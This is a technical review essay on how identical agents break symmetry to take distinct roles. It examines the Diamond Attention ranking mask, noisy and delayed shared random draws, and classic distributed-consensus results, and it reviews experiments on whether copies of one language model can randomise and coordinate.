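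It would also be useful to compare against agents that receive their ranks as a plain input, without a mask. Morris and colleagues' noisy observations come close to this, but Patil and colleagues compare against neither approach. Patil and colleagues' results show that agents with a ranking mask can beat agents with no information about rank, but not that a mask is the best way to provide that information.

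The claim about changed conditions also rests mainly on this one pair of maps. In Food Collection, the mask made little difference when agents trained in groups of four were tested in groups of eight. In the XOR game with an extra player, the version with the mask did worse. A mask that helps in one of three such changes may still be valuable, but testing more pairs of maps, with repeated training runs on each, would show how often it helps.

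### Why training fails with five players

Diamond Attention solved the XOR game with two and three players, but training failed in larger games. Patil and colleagues write in one place that it fails at five players and in another that it fails above five. Reward shaping, or adding smaller rewards to guide learning, didn't fix the problem. They attribute the failure to how rarely players succeed by chance. Five players choosing at random among five actions all pick different ones with probability 5!/5⁵, or about 3.8%.

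The rarity of wins can't be the whole explanation, because 50,000 random games would include about 1,900 wins. Five actions can also be assigned to five ranks in 120 ways, and all of them earn the same reward, so early wins don't steer the network toward any one of them.

The players' influence on one another also weakens as the group grows. Suppose that the first-ranked player has already learned to choose A, and the others apart from the second-ranked player still choose at random. The second-ranked player always loses if it chooses A. If it chooses another action, its chance of winning depends on the number of players:

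| Players and actions | Chance of winning after avoiding A |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.048 |

With five players, the reward for avoiding a teammate's action is therefore about 21 times smaller than with two, and random variation in the results can easily hide it. The movement tasks avoid this problem because they reward partial success. An agent that moves closer to a free landmark immediately gets a higher reward, even if its teammates are still in each other's way.

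Patil and colleagues suggest that agents could learn from stored experience or train on gradually harder games. Once the agents have ranks, they need no training for the XOR game itself. Learning is worthwhile when the roles a task needs aren't known in advance.

### Ranks that change at every step

In tasks that last many steps, the policy must work even though the ranks keep changing. Suppose two robots start side by side, midway between two landmarks, and the policy sends the first-ranked robot left and the other right. If they followed this rule at every step, they would swap directions about half the time and wander back and forth. A better policy uses ranks only for the first move. After that, the robots are in different places, and each can head for the nearer landmark whatever its rank.

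For some roles, agents cannot tell from their observations who held the role before. If four robots draw new random numbers at every step and the role always goes to the first-ranked, the chance that the same robot holds it for ten steps is 1/4⁹, or one in 262,144. The robots would do better to keep one set of draws until they finish such a job.

In both movement tasks, Patil and colleagues' snapshots of the network show high-ranked agents concentrating their attention on a few items and low-ranked agents spreading theirs more widely across teammates. Patil and colleagues describe the high-ranked agents as temporary leaders. But the mask produces part of this pattern by leaving high-ranked agents few teammates to attend to, so the snapshots don't establish that the other agents follow them.

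They also suggest that an enemy would find random ranks harder to predict or jam than cues from the surroundings, and warn that this could make the method attractive for military swarms. Good random draws are unpredictable, but the agents broadcast them. An enemy that overhears the broadcast learns the ranking when the agents do, and one that blocks it can leave them without a common ranking. Even without an enemy, the method assumes that every draw reaches every agent within the same time step.

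## What noisy and delayed observations do to a shared ranking

Ranking agents by random draws works because every agent sorts the same list of numbers. If the agents receive slightly different lists, or the same list at different times, each still gets a clear ranking, but the rankings may not match.

### Two agents that misread each other's draws

Suppose agents A and B draw numbers a and b uniformly between 0 and 1. Each knows its own draw exactly but reads the other's with a random error, so A reads b + x and B reads a + y. The errors x and y are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

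A concludes that it leads if a − b is greater than x. B concludes that A leads if a − b is greater than −y. They disagree when the gap a − b falls between x and −y, an interval of length |x + y|. Gaps near zero have a probability density of 1, so the chance of landing in a short interval there is about equal to its length. The sum x + y is Gaussian with standard deviation σ√2, and its average size is √(2/π) times that. Therefore

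P(A and B disagree) ≈ average of |x + y| = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

For σ = 0.05 this gives 5.6%. The exact figure is lower, at 5.4%, because the density falls slightly on either side of zero. In half of these cases both agents believe they lead, and in the other half neither does. At the doorway, the robots would collide or wait for each other about once in 18 exchanges.

With three agents, the rankings can conflict more badly. Suppose A, B and C draw 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49.

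| Agent | A's draw as it reads it | B's draw as it reads it | C's draw as it reads it | Its ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 | A, B, C |
| B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | B, C, A |
| C | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 | C, A, B |

No reading is off by more than 0.05, yet each agent ranks itself first. In Diamond Attention, each agent would therefore mask both teammates and act as the top-ranked agent. A vote wouldn't settle the order either, because A is ahead of B in two of the three rankings, B is ahead of C in two, and C is ahead of A in two.

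Larger groups have more pairs that can disagree. Eight agents form 28 pairs, so with σ = 0.05 they average about 1.5 disagreements per exchange.

### Sending the draws as bits

These errors arise because the agents send a draw as a continuous signal, such as the strength of a radio wave. They could instead send it as 24 bits, each a signal of strength 0 or 1, and read anything above 0.5 as a 1. With σ = 0.05, a bit is misread only if the noise reaches ten standard deviations. The chance that either agent misreads any of the other's bits is below one in 10²¹.

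This takes 24 signals instead of one, but using those 24 signals to repeat the continuous draw helps far less. Averaging 24 readings divides the error by √24 ≈ 4.9, and the agents still disagree about 1.1% of the time. Coding works better because the sender never transmits a value near the boundary between two readings.

With σ = 0.25, a receiver misreads about 2.3% of single bits. If the sender repeats each bit nine times and the receiver averages the signals, the error rate falls to about one in a billion. Agents can also add check bits, which let the receiver detect and discard most corrupted messages. The receiver then lacks that sender's number instead of using a wrong one.

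### Why redrawing close calls creates new boundaries

Agents that can't use coded bits might avoid near-ties by drawing again whenever the gap they observe is smaller than 0.2. With σ = 0.05, they would then almost never both claim to lead. But if the true gap is close to 0.2 in either direction, one agent may see 0.21 and accept the result while the other sees 0.19 and draws again. The agents disagree in this way in about 9% of exchanges.

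In half of these cases, the agent that accepts the result is ahead, so it goes through the doorway while the other waits for a new draw, which does no harm. In the other half, the accepting agent is behind, so it waits for the other agent, which is waiting for a new draw. A margin is therefore useful if waiting is less harmful than colliding, but it can't guarantee that both agents act by a fixed deadline.

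Leslie Lamport described the general difficulty in *Buridan's Principle*, written in December 1984 and named after a donkey that starves because it stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay. The principle is that no mechanism can turn a continuously varying input into a discrete choice within a fixed time for every possible input. Lamport recalls a psychologist's formula in which the time people take to choose between two options grew without limit as the options became equally good, although the psychologist drew a curve with a finite peak through the data.

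*Buridan’s ass in coordination games*, an online essay on decision theory, describes a game in which two players share a reward and each chooses X or Y. If both choose X they earn 1, if both choose Y they earn u, and if they differ they earn nothing. The value of u is between 0 and 2, and each player sees it with a separate error of at most ε. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate after seeing u. Agreeing on who leads is the same kind of problem, with "A leads" and "B leads" as the options.

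The natural rule is to choose Y if u looks greater than 1. It fails when u is very close to 1, because one player may see 0.997 and the other 1.002. The essay proves that every other rule also fails for some u, as long as the players make their choices independently. Noise makes player 1's chance of choosing Y change continuously with u, which leaves three possibilities:

- The chance is at least 1/2 when u = 0. The players then earn at most 0.5 on average, although they could have earned 1.
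- The chance is at most 1/2 when u = 2. They then earn at most 1.5, although they could have earned 2.
- Otherwise, the chance rises from below 1/2 to above it, so it equals exactly 1/2 for some u in between. For that u, the players match only half the time, whatever player 2 does.

In each case, there is a value of u for which the players lose at least 0.5 on average.

A shared random number removes most of this loss. After seeing their own values of u, both players see the same number R, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each player chooses Y if R is below f(v), where v is the value of u that player saw. The function f rises linearly from 0 at v = 1 − √ε to 1 at v = 1 + √ε. For ε = 0.01, these endpoints are 0.9 and 1.1. The players who saw 0.997 and 1.002 get f = 0.485 and f = 0.51, so they choose differently only if R falls between these two numbers, which happens 2.5% of the time. For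 any u, the players choose differently with probability at most √ε, and they lose at most 2√ε + ε on average.

Readers of the essay objected that players who know how likely each value of u is don't need a random number, because they can agree in advance on a threshold that u rarely comes near. According to the essay, this is true if the players can forecast u reliably. The random number matters when an opponent picks u, or when the players can't predict u well enough to avoid ties.

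The same distinction applies to a ranking. Suppose two robots, North and South, let the one with more charge go first. If their charges stayed almost equal for hours, they could disagree repeatedly about which should go. A random threshold, new each time and known exactly to both, would make each disagreement unlikely. But if the robots compared random draws instead, the gap between the draws would already be unpredictable, so randomizing the threshold would do little to lower the 5.4% average. Anonymous robots also could not use a shared number to choose between "North" and "South", because they have no such names.

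### Draws that arrive late

Delay can do more damage than noise. Suppose two agents, A and B, draw new numbers at every step. A acts on the current pair of draws, while B always acts on the previous pair. The two pairs are independent, so the agents agree on the leader only half the time. Using more bits per number doesn't help, because B already reads every number correctly and the error comes from the delay.

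The result is the same if each agent compares its own current draw with the other's previous one. If only the messages from A to B are late, both agents use B's current draw and agree 2/3 of the time.

A constant delay is easy to correct. If every message takes exactly one step, each agent can compare the draws from the previous step, including its own. When delays vary, agents can keep each draw for a whole numbered period. During period 6 they exchange draws labelled "7", and they all switch to the new ranking when period 7 begins. Delayed messages do no harm if they arrive before then. The labels prevent agents from mixing draws from different periods, much as round numbers protect some ring elections from old messages.

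This requires a common clock, though not a perfect one. If each period lasts 20 steps and one of two agents has a clock that is one step behind, the two follow different rankings for one step in 20. Those rankings put different agents first half the time, so the agents conflict in 2.5% of steps instead of 50%.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) uses labels in a similar way. Its agents put a term number on every message, and a candidate becomes leader for a term only after it collects votes from a quorum, a required number of different agents. If the group makes no progress, the agents time out and hold another election in the next term. Counting votes from different agents requires identities, so the method suits agents that already have names.

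### Lost messages and the coordinated attack

Agents can handle occasional message loss by repeating their draws throughout the period. If the network loses each message independently with probability one half, the chance that a given receiver misses all ten copies of a draw is 1 in 1,024. Eight agents form 56 sender-receiver pairs, so at least one agent misses a draw in about 5% of periods. With 20 copies, this happens about once in 19,000 periods.

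With longer periods, a breakdown can leave a role empty for longer. An agent that breaks down just after sending its draw for the next period can leave its role empty for the rest of the current period and all of the next, or almost 40 steps if each lasts 20. An agent that doesn't receive a teammate's draw can either rank itself without that teammate, and perhaps take a role one place too high, or stand aside and leave its own role empty.

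The agents could agree to switch rankings only after everyone confirms that it has all the draws. But a confirmation can also get lost, and so can a confirmation of the confirmation. This is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978 as a story about two generals who will win only if both attack, but any message between them may get lost.

No deterministic program can meet all three of the requirements Aspnes states. The generals must always make the same choice, they must decide within a fixed number of rounds, and they must follow their initial preference if they share one and every pigeon arrives.

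The proof starts with a run in which both generals want to attack and every message arrives, so both attack. If the last message is lost, its sender can't tell and still attacks, so the other general has to do the same. Repeating this step removes every message, and both still attack. The proof then changes the generals' preferences to "retreat" one at a time. Each time, the general whose preference stays the same can't tell, so both still attack. Finally, it restores the messages one by one. Both generals now want to retreat and every message arrives, but they still attack, which breaks the third requirement.

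Names don't help, because the two generals can already tell each other apart. Random draws help only if the generals accept some risk. In an algorithm that Aspnes describes, one process draws a secret number, the key, between 1 and r, where r is the number of rounds. Every process keeps track of its level. Level 1 means that it has heard from everyone, level 2 means that it knows everyone else has reached level 1, and so on. After r rounds, a process attacks if it knows that every process wanted to attack, knows the key, and has a level at least as high as the key.

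The final levels never differ by more than one, so the processes disagree only if the key equals the higher level. After r rounds, the chance of this is at most 1/r, as long as which messages are lost doesn't depend on the key. The risk is therefore at most 10% after ten rounds and 1% after 100. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch proved that no algorithm can get the risk below 1/(r + 1) if a single vote to retreat must stop the attack.

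These limits apply to the worst possible pattern of losses. If losses are independent, the chance of failure falls exponentially as the draws are repeated, as in the example with eight agents. But a robot that drives behind a concrete wall may lose every message for minutes, however often the others resend them. The algorithm also needs one particular process to choose the key, so anonymous agents would have to elect that process first.

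### Crashes, and what Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved

In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved a different limit, for asynchronous systems in which every message arrives eventually. If even one process may crash, no deterministic program can guarantee that the others will reach consensus, because a process can't tell whether another has crashed or is only slow. If it waits, it may wait forever, and if it goes ahead, a late message from the slow process may contain information that would have changed the result.

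The proof begins with a starting point from which either outcome is possible. Changing one input at a time can turn a starting point that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, so at some step a single change switches the outcome. If the process whose input changed crashes before sending anything, the others can't tell the starting points before and after that change apart, so at least one of the two must allow both outcomes. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson then show that an adversary can always order message deliveries to keep both outcomes possible, so the processes may never decide.

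Patil and colleagues cite Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem alongside Angluin's as further evidence that deterministic coordination is fragile, but the two theorems concern different obstacles. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's holds even if every process has a unique name, but only if processes can crash. Angluin's applies when processes lack unique names, even if none of them can crash.

Michael Ben-Or had already published a randomised way around the crash problem in 1983. In the version for n processes of which at most f may crash, where f is less than n/2, every process holds a value of 0 or 1. Each round has two steps:

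1. Each process sends its value and waits for n − f values, including its own. If it receives the same value from more than n/2 processes, it proposes that value. Otherwise it sends an empty proposal.
2. Each process waits for n − f proposals. If more than f of them name the same value, it settles on that value. If at least one names a value, it adopts that value for the next round. If all are empty, it flips a coin for its next value.

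Two majorities always overlap, so the processes can't propose both 0 and 1 in the same round. If one process settles on 1, more than f processes proposed 1. Every other process misses at most f proposals, so it receives at least one proposal of 1 and adopts 1. In the next round, all the working processes hold 1 and settle on it.

Otherwise, the coin flips eventually produce enough equal values, and the processes agree with probability one. If three processes all flip, for example, their coins match one time in four. With independent coins, large groups may need very many rounds.

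The doorway robots flip coins until the results differ so that one can be elected, whereas Ben-Or's processes reach agreement once enough of their coins match. A team might need both random draws to create an order and a consensus algorithm to agree on whether to start using it. Ben-Or's processes count votes and don't need names, but they must be given the number of processes (n) and the number that may fail (f).

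### Whether Diamond Attention tolerates delays and failures

Patil and colleagues write that their system tolerates failed agents and slow communication in ways that fixed-sequence methods can't, because it doesn't rely on synchronised global communication. But they list as a limitation that agents must share their random numbers within a single time step. They add that agents on networks with only direct links would need a separate consensus procedure.

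In a fixed sequence, one silent agent can hold up everyone after it. Agents that draw new ranks at every step can rank themselves without it at the next exchange, but they need to agree on who is missing. Suppose A, B and C draw 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and A crashes after its number has reached B but not C. B ranks itself second behind A, and C ranks itself second behind B, so nobody takes the first role.

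The claim about delay is harder to defend. Late messages do the most harm when agents draw new numbers at every step, because the last step's numbers carry no information about the current ones. If each agent used its own current draw and its partner's previous one, a team that otherwise always wins the two-player XOR game would win only half the time. None of Patil and colleagues' three sets of experiments included late or missing messages, so their results give no evidence either way. A version that keeps the same draws for several steps would be a better candidate for a slow network.

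### When noise helps agents separate

Noise can also break a tie. If two identical robots measure the width of the doorway, one may read 1.01 metres and the other 0.99, and a rule such as "go if you read more than a metre" sends only one of them through. If the errors are new each time and neither robot sees the other's reading, this is private randomness, so the rule breaks the tie at most half the time in a single round. A lasting difference works better. If one robot's sensor always reads two centimetres too high, that offset can act as an agent number until someone recalibrates the sensor.

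In *Acting on the Unseen* (2026), robots learn which tasks suit them, and only one robot can serve a task at a time. Robots that learned independently, using a standard rule for trying promising options, collided on about 97% of their attempts. Robots that built more personal estimates of their rewards collided on about 12%. They didn't exchange messages to divide the tasks, but they usually chose different ones because their estimates differed.

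Such differences come from the robots' circumstances and may not last. In the dark, for example, two cameras may both return a black image. Patil and colleagues argue that random ranks are safer because agents generate them internally and don't depend on conditions staying the same. This is a good argument for exchanging random draws in general, though their StarCraft test doesn't show whether tie-breaking explains its result.

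### Experiments with late and missing messages

The clearest recent measurements of role conflicts come from robots that don't learn. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) compared six programmed methods for dividing ten places to visit among four simulated robots. They counted a duplicate whenever a robot reached a place that a teammate had already visited. When each method was set to keep the team's total travel low, the methods' averages across 24 kinds of poor communication ranged from 1.15 to 3.41 duplicates per mission.

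In a second test, the robots had to agree on a complete division of the places before moving. Lott and Honary called a division stable if it assigned every place exactly once and then stayed unchanged for a set number of rounds. With half of all messages lost, the number of stable results in 100 attempts was as follows:

| Method | How the robots divide the places | Stable results |
|---|---|---|
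| DMCHBA | Each computes the same optimal matching | 100 |
| HIPC | Each predicts its teammates' plans, and they exchange claims | 100 |
| ACBBA | They exchange bids | 9 |
| DGA | They exchange complete plans and improve them | 4 |
| PI | They exchange estimates of what each place adds to a route | 3 |

DMCHBA's initial assignment succeeded because it didn't depend on messages that could be lost. Every robot started with the same exact list of places and positions and applied the same rule to it, so they all reached the same result, just as agents with identical lists of draws get identical rankings. Once the robots were moving, they relied on the faulty network to learn about one another's progress, and DMCHBA's robots made 1.71 duplicate visits per mission when set to keep the longest route short. Lott and Honary did not subject collision-avoidance messages to loss, so their results concern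 wasted work and not crashes.

In *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026), duplicate work fell from 14.67 actions per episode to zero when robots announced which tasks they were claiming, instead of only which ones they had finished. In a condition where more robots could compete for the same tasks, it fell from 75.95 to zero. Repeating the claims helped when the network lost messages.

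Audrito, Basso and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Aggregate Programming in a Multi-Robot Service Prototype*, tested a repeated election on real robots that guide students to books in a university library. The robot with the best score for a request leads, but it starts the task only after leading for a set number of consecutive rounds. Another robot can take over only if its score is better by a set percentage. These rules prevent brief errors from switching the roles back and forth. If the network splits in two, both halves can still send a robot to the same shelf, and the robots resolve the conflict when they reconnect. Two robots at one shelf do little harm, so it is acceptable here for the election to be temporarily wrong sometimes.

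Experiments with learning agents report rewards more often than role conflicts. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, trained agents whose messages arrived one to five steps late. On one StarCraft map, their method won 92% of battles with the mildest delays and 73% with the harshest. The strongest alternative's win rate fell from 66% to 45%. These figures show that delay hurts the team, but not how often two agents took the same role.

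Gao and colleagues also measured how much an agent's action probabilities change when current messages replace late ones. The change was smaller with their method than with the others, mainly because each sender predicts its own future observations and includes them in its message. In *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026), the receiver similarly estimates the present situation from old messages. Prediction works for a teammate's position, since a robot can't move far in a few steps, but not for a fresh random draw, which is independent of everything before it. A sender could make its next few draws and transmit them in advance, which again amounts to labelling each draw with its period.

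Agents can also learn to rely less on messages. *MAST* (2025) compares two versions of a learned policy, one trained with complete information and one trained with parts of that information masked. The first did better under central control, but its success fell as delays grew, while the second was unaffected. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), agents that receive no messages continue with their earlier plans, and performance degrades when communication is off 95% of the time. Continuing with an old plan is safe if it fits the plans that teammates are following. Similarly, old ranks work if all the agents keep their ranks from the same exchange, but fail if some agents have moved on to the next.

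## Whether copies of one language model can take different roles

The learning agents described so far use networks trained for one kind of task. Many teams of agents now consist of copies of one language model, a general-purpose network that generates text in response to a written prompt. A developer might start five copies to divide up a programming job, or give each robot in a group its own copy. Usually nobody has trained the copies to work together, so they can take different roles only if their prompts, messages or random choices differ.

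### How copies resemble anonymous processes

Copies of a model have the same parameters, so they run the same program, and the prompt serves as their starting memory. Copies with the same prompt calculate the same probabilities for the first token (a word or part of a word) of their replies. Each copy then draws a token, adds it to the text and calculates the probabilities for the next one.

A setting called the temperature controls how random these draws are. If zᵢ is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature,

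P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

As T approaches 0, the highest-scoring token gets all the probability, and copies with the same prompt become deterministic anonymous processes. At higher temperatures, each copy has private randomness. Suppose that at T = 1 a model chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Two copies then choose differently 18% of the time. At T = 2, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the copies differ 37.5% of the time. At T = 0.5, they differ only 2.4% of the time. At any temperature, two copies choosing between A and B in one round differ at most 50% of the time.

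Temperature 0 doesn't always remove all randomness. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, point out that a provider's servers can introduce variation. When they asked GPT-4 to flip a fair coin at temperature 0, only 65% of its responses were heads. Two copies might therefore take different roles by accident, but a designer can't rely on this.

Names and message histories can also distinguish copies. A prompt that begins "You are agent 2" gives a copy a number, and two copies that have received different messages have different memories. Many experiments on teams of language models use names, different message histories, or both, so their agents are not anonymous even when they share a model.

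### Copies that try to give different answers

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested copies that really were anonymous. They put 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world", to 301 people and 16 language models. One group of people only had to give a valid answer, a second had to match another participant's answer, and a third had to give a different one. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, in separate calls with no shared memory. The table gives the chance that two independent answers were the same.

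| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of a model are much better than people at giving the same answer, but much worse at giving different ones. Two agents that each pick evenly among m answers agree 1/m of the time, so the copies' agreement rate of 27% is equivalent to picking among fewer than four answers, and the human rate of 4% is equivalent to picking among 25.

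The models varied widely around this average. When copies had to give different answers, those of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, about as often as when they had to match. Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025, and most of the developers have released newer models since.

In their written reasoning, the models usually made the sensible plan to pick something obscure. But two copies that search for an obscure city in the same way may well choose the same one. When told that they faced an identical copy, the models wrote more often about randomising, but their agreement fell by only two percentage points.

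Ballestero and colleagues then varied the copies' randomness by running ten of the models at the highest and lowest temperatures available. The highest setting reduced agreement under all three instructions, so it made copies worse at matching and better at differing, though still not as good at differing as people.

The effect was larger when the models first listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random. Two copies then agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models simply tried to differ. The copies therefore knew enough answers to produce more variety than they normally did. Their picks were still far from uniform, since an even choice from 100 answers would match only 1% of the time. A few topics, however, such as months, have far fewer than 100 answers.

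When one copy picked from its list and the other tried to differ, they agreed only 4% of the time, as rarely as people did. But the two copies had different instructions, so the experimenter had already broken the tie.

### How badly language models flip coins

To act differently from an identical copy, a language model must both decide to randomise and be able to produce randomness. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates these two steps with a game in which the best strategy is to play completely at random. It reports that the stronger of its five models randomised more, especially when the prompt stated that uniform random play was the equilibrium.

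Producing the randomness is harder. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked several models to flip a coin at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Llama 3 gave heads in all 660 flips at temperatures up to 1.0. At 1.5 it gave heads 97% of the time, so two copies would differ in only about 6% of rounds. Going higher wasn't practical because the models began to write text in which the researchers couldn't find a coin flip.

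Longer sequences of flips are not much better. When Llama 3 wrote 20 flips, 81.6% of its sequences began with heads, tails, heads, heads, even at temperature 1.5. Two copies would therefore produce the same first four flips about two-thirds of the time, compared with one time in 16 for fair coins.

Language models also pick some numbers much more often than others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model, asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, picked 42 in 78% of calls. Two copies would both pick 42 in 61% of exchanges, whereas uniform draws would tie on any number in only 1%. When 42 was forbidden, the model picked 37 in 52% of calls.

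Part of the cause is instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares models before and after this training, and in all 15 usable pairs the choices became less uniform. Mixing different models may not help much when the range of numbers is small, because many models tend to pick the same number. In 28 of 33 tests of tuned models, the most common choice from 1 to 10 was 7.

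How a program requests random numbers also affects how well they fit the intended distribution. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When a model wrote 1,000 draws in one reply, the median pass rate was 7%. When it made each draw in a separate call, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. The separate-call result is the one that applies to a team of copies, because each copy draws without seeing the others' draws.

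Asking for a longer number may partly reduce a model's bias toward certain numbers. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models chose four-digit codes almost uniformly, although many were heavily biased on smaller ranges. The results can also depend on the language of the prompt. When choosing a number from −10 to 10, Kimi K2.5 spread its choices fairly evenly in English but always gave one favourite number in Chinese.

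If copies can exchange their draws and try again after a tie, bias alone only slows them down, as it does the doorway robots. But the robots' flips are independent, and Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that models switch between heads and tails more often than independent flips would. Two copies that have both just written "heads" will both lean towards "tails" next, so they may tie again.

### Random numbers from outside the model

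A language model can often run ordinary software that supplies good random numbers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) finds that sufficiently powerful models can generate fairly good random numbers with tools, or by working through the steps of a pseudorandom generator in writing, though the second method needs a lot of computation for each draw. A model that uses tools may still write a fixed seed into its program, and copies that write the same program would then tie every time.

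Another approach is String Seed of Thought, in which the model writes a random string and then calculates its choice from it. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the steps from string to choice are opaque and hard to trust. In a team, every copy also uses the same model to write its string, so the method separates the copies only if their strings differ.

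These tests measure the quality of the random numbers, but not whether copies can use them to take different roles. Ballestero and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving each copy a persona with the age, sex, occupation and education of a randomly chosen participant in their study. This made the copies' prompts different without specifying which answer to give. The personas made the models behave more like people, but when the task was to give different answers, the copies still agreed more often than people did.

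A more direct remedy would be to have ordinary software draw a random number for each copy, share the numbers, and write each copy's rank into its prompt. None of these experiments tried this. It would probably work with models that can use an agent number, because a rank in the prompt serves as an agent number. The designer would get the benefit of labels without deciding in advance which copy gets which label.

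### Why predicting a copy of yourself does not help

People often coordinate by guessing what others will do. Copies of a model can try this too, but they use the same reasoning to guess. If each expects the other to take the red ball, both choose the blue one.

Yuan and colleagues tested prediction in the task where two copies have ten steps to collect eight targets without exchanging messages. In one version, a target counts only if exactly one agent selects it. In another, both agents must select it together, and a third version mixes the two kinds of target. Every prompt assigned its agent the role of leader or follower, and the sampling temperature was 0.7.

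| How each copy decides | Targets for one agent | Targets for both agents | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the scene alone | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| By predicting its teammate | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| By dividing the work according to roles | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to meet at a target, but only about 30% of the time when they had to split up. Prediction still raised success in the splitting task, since even a wrong guess can lead two copies to different targets. It lowered success in the meeting task, where several targets could look equally obvious and each copy chose one separately.

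Better reasoning does not remove the problem either. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5 about a game in which two players win if they pull the same one of five levers. Each player has its own private numbering of the levers. The model correctly worked out that if both players switch to the lever the other just pulled, they swap places. Exactly one of them must switch while the other stays.

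It then proposed a rule in which both players start with the lever they know as number 1. After that, a player follows if the other's lever has a higher number than its own, and otherwise stays.

The rule fails because both players use it. Unless their first levers are the same, each sees the other at a number above 1, so both follow and they swap levers. Each then sees the other at lever 1, which is lower than the number it has moved to, so both stay where they are forever. The model's reasoning depends on one player seeing a lower number whenever the other sees a higher one. That would be true if the players shared a common numbering, but they don't have one.

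### Labels and rules for using them

Theory of Scene, the most successful method in Yuan and colleagues' table, uses the copies' similarity. Each copy reads its public role, works out whether the targets require the copies to split up or meet, and derives a plan for the whole team. For example, both copies might sort the balls by colour name and assign the first half of the list to the leader and the second half to the follower. They reach the same plan because they reason alike, and each knows its part from its role. The method's average success rate across the three versions was 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for prediction.

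The method assumes that someone has assigned the labels. Without labels, copies using it at temperature 0 still completed every meeting task but almost never completed the splitting task, so the method doesn't show that anonymous copies can separate.

Labels alone weren't enough either. With ordinary prompts at temperature 0, copies named leader and follower completed no episodes of the splitting task, just like copies with identical prompts. The word "leader" doesn't indicate which ball to take. After every collision, both copies changed their choice in the same way and collided again.

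Showing the copies different things can replace a label when they need to split up, but it can also stop them from meeting. Yuan and colleagues showed one copy the list of targets in reverse order. Copies that decided from the scene alone then succeeded in 94.7% of splitting tasks, up from 40.7%, because each went for the first target on its own list. For the same reason, their success in meeting tasks fell from 96.7% to zero. Copies using Theory of Scene still succeeded in 99.3% of splitting tasks and 93.3% of meeting tasks, because they could sort the names themselves to recover a common order.

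Some recent models seem to use a label without being told to. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single rounds of seven kinds of two-player game, with two to ten actions each. They told the players in the prompts that the other player was the same model. They scored the results on a scale from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the result of the least rewarding equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy.

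Games that reward different choices were the hardest. Several small open-weight models scored below −0.5 in these games, meaning their copies mostly chose the same action. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two newest models tested, scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds of game, including those that reward different choices.

Anonymous copies could not have done so well. In the XOR game, the best they can do is flip fair coins, which is the equilibrium that defines a score of 0. Something must therefore have distinguished the copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no index to break the tie, but they also describe querying the copies "as Players 1 and 2". If each copy's prompt included its player number, a rule such as "player 1 takes the first action" would explain the high score. A difference between the two players' payoffs could also have distinguished them.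 In either case, the result shows that a strong model can use a small asymmetry to take different roles, and repeating the test with identical prompts would show whether it needs one.

The other new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached the best joint result in five of the seven kinds of game. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test either model in larger groups, because of the cost. The open-weight models did much worse in teams, particularly when there were three actions instead of two.

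### Elections among agents with names

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) includes leader election in a set of tests based on classic problems in distributed computing. Copies of a model form a network of 4, 8 or 16 agents and send written messages to their neighbours for 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the greatest distance between any two agents. Each agent then answers whether it is the leader, and the group succeeds only if exactly one says yes.

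Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 96% and o4-mini in 92%. Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 38% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 19%. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

Each prompt gives the agent a unique name and the total number of agents, so the agents are not anonymous and a deterministic rule is enough to elect a leader. If every agent keeps passing on the alphabetically first name it has heard, all of them know that name after D rounds, and its owner leads. The test therefore measures whether agents can agree on such a rule in time. Many could not, as some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and in others each agent followed its own strategy without telling its neighbours.

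Agreeing on a single value is easier than electing a leader, as in classical theory. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached consensus in 69% of runs, more than three times its success rate in elections. Every task was harder in larger networks, and with 100 agents Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never succeeded.

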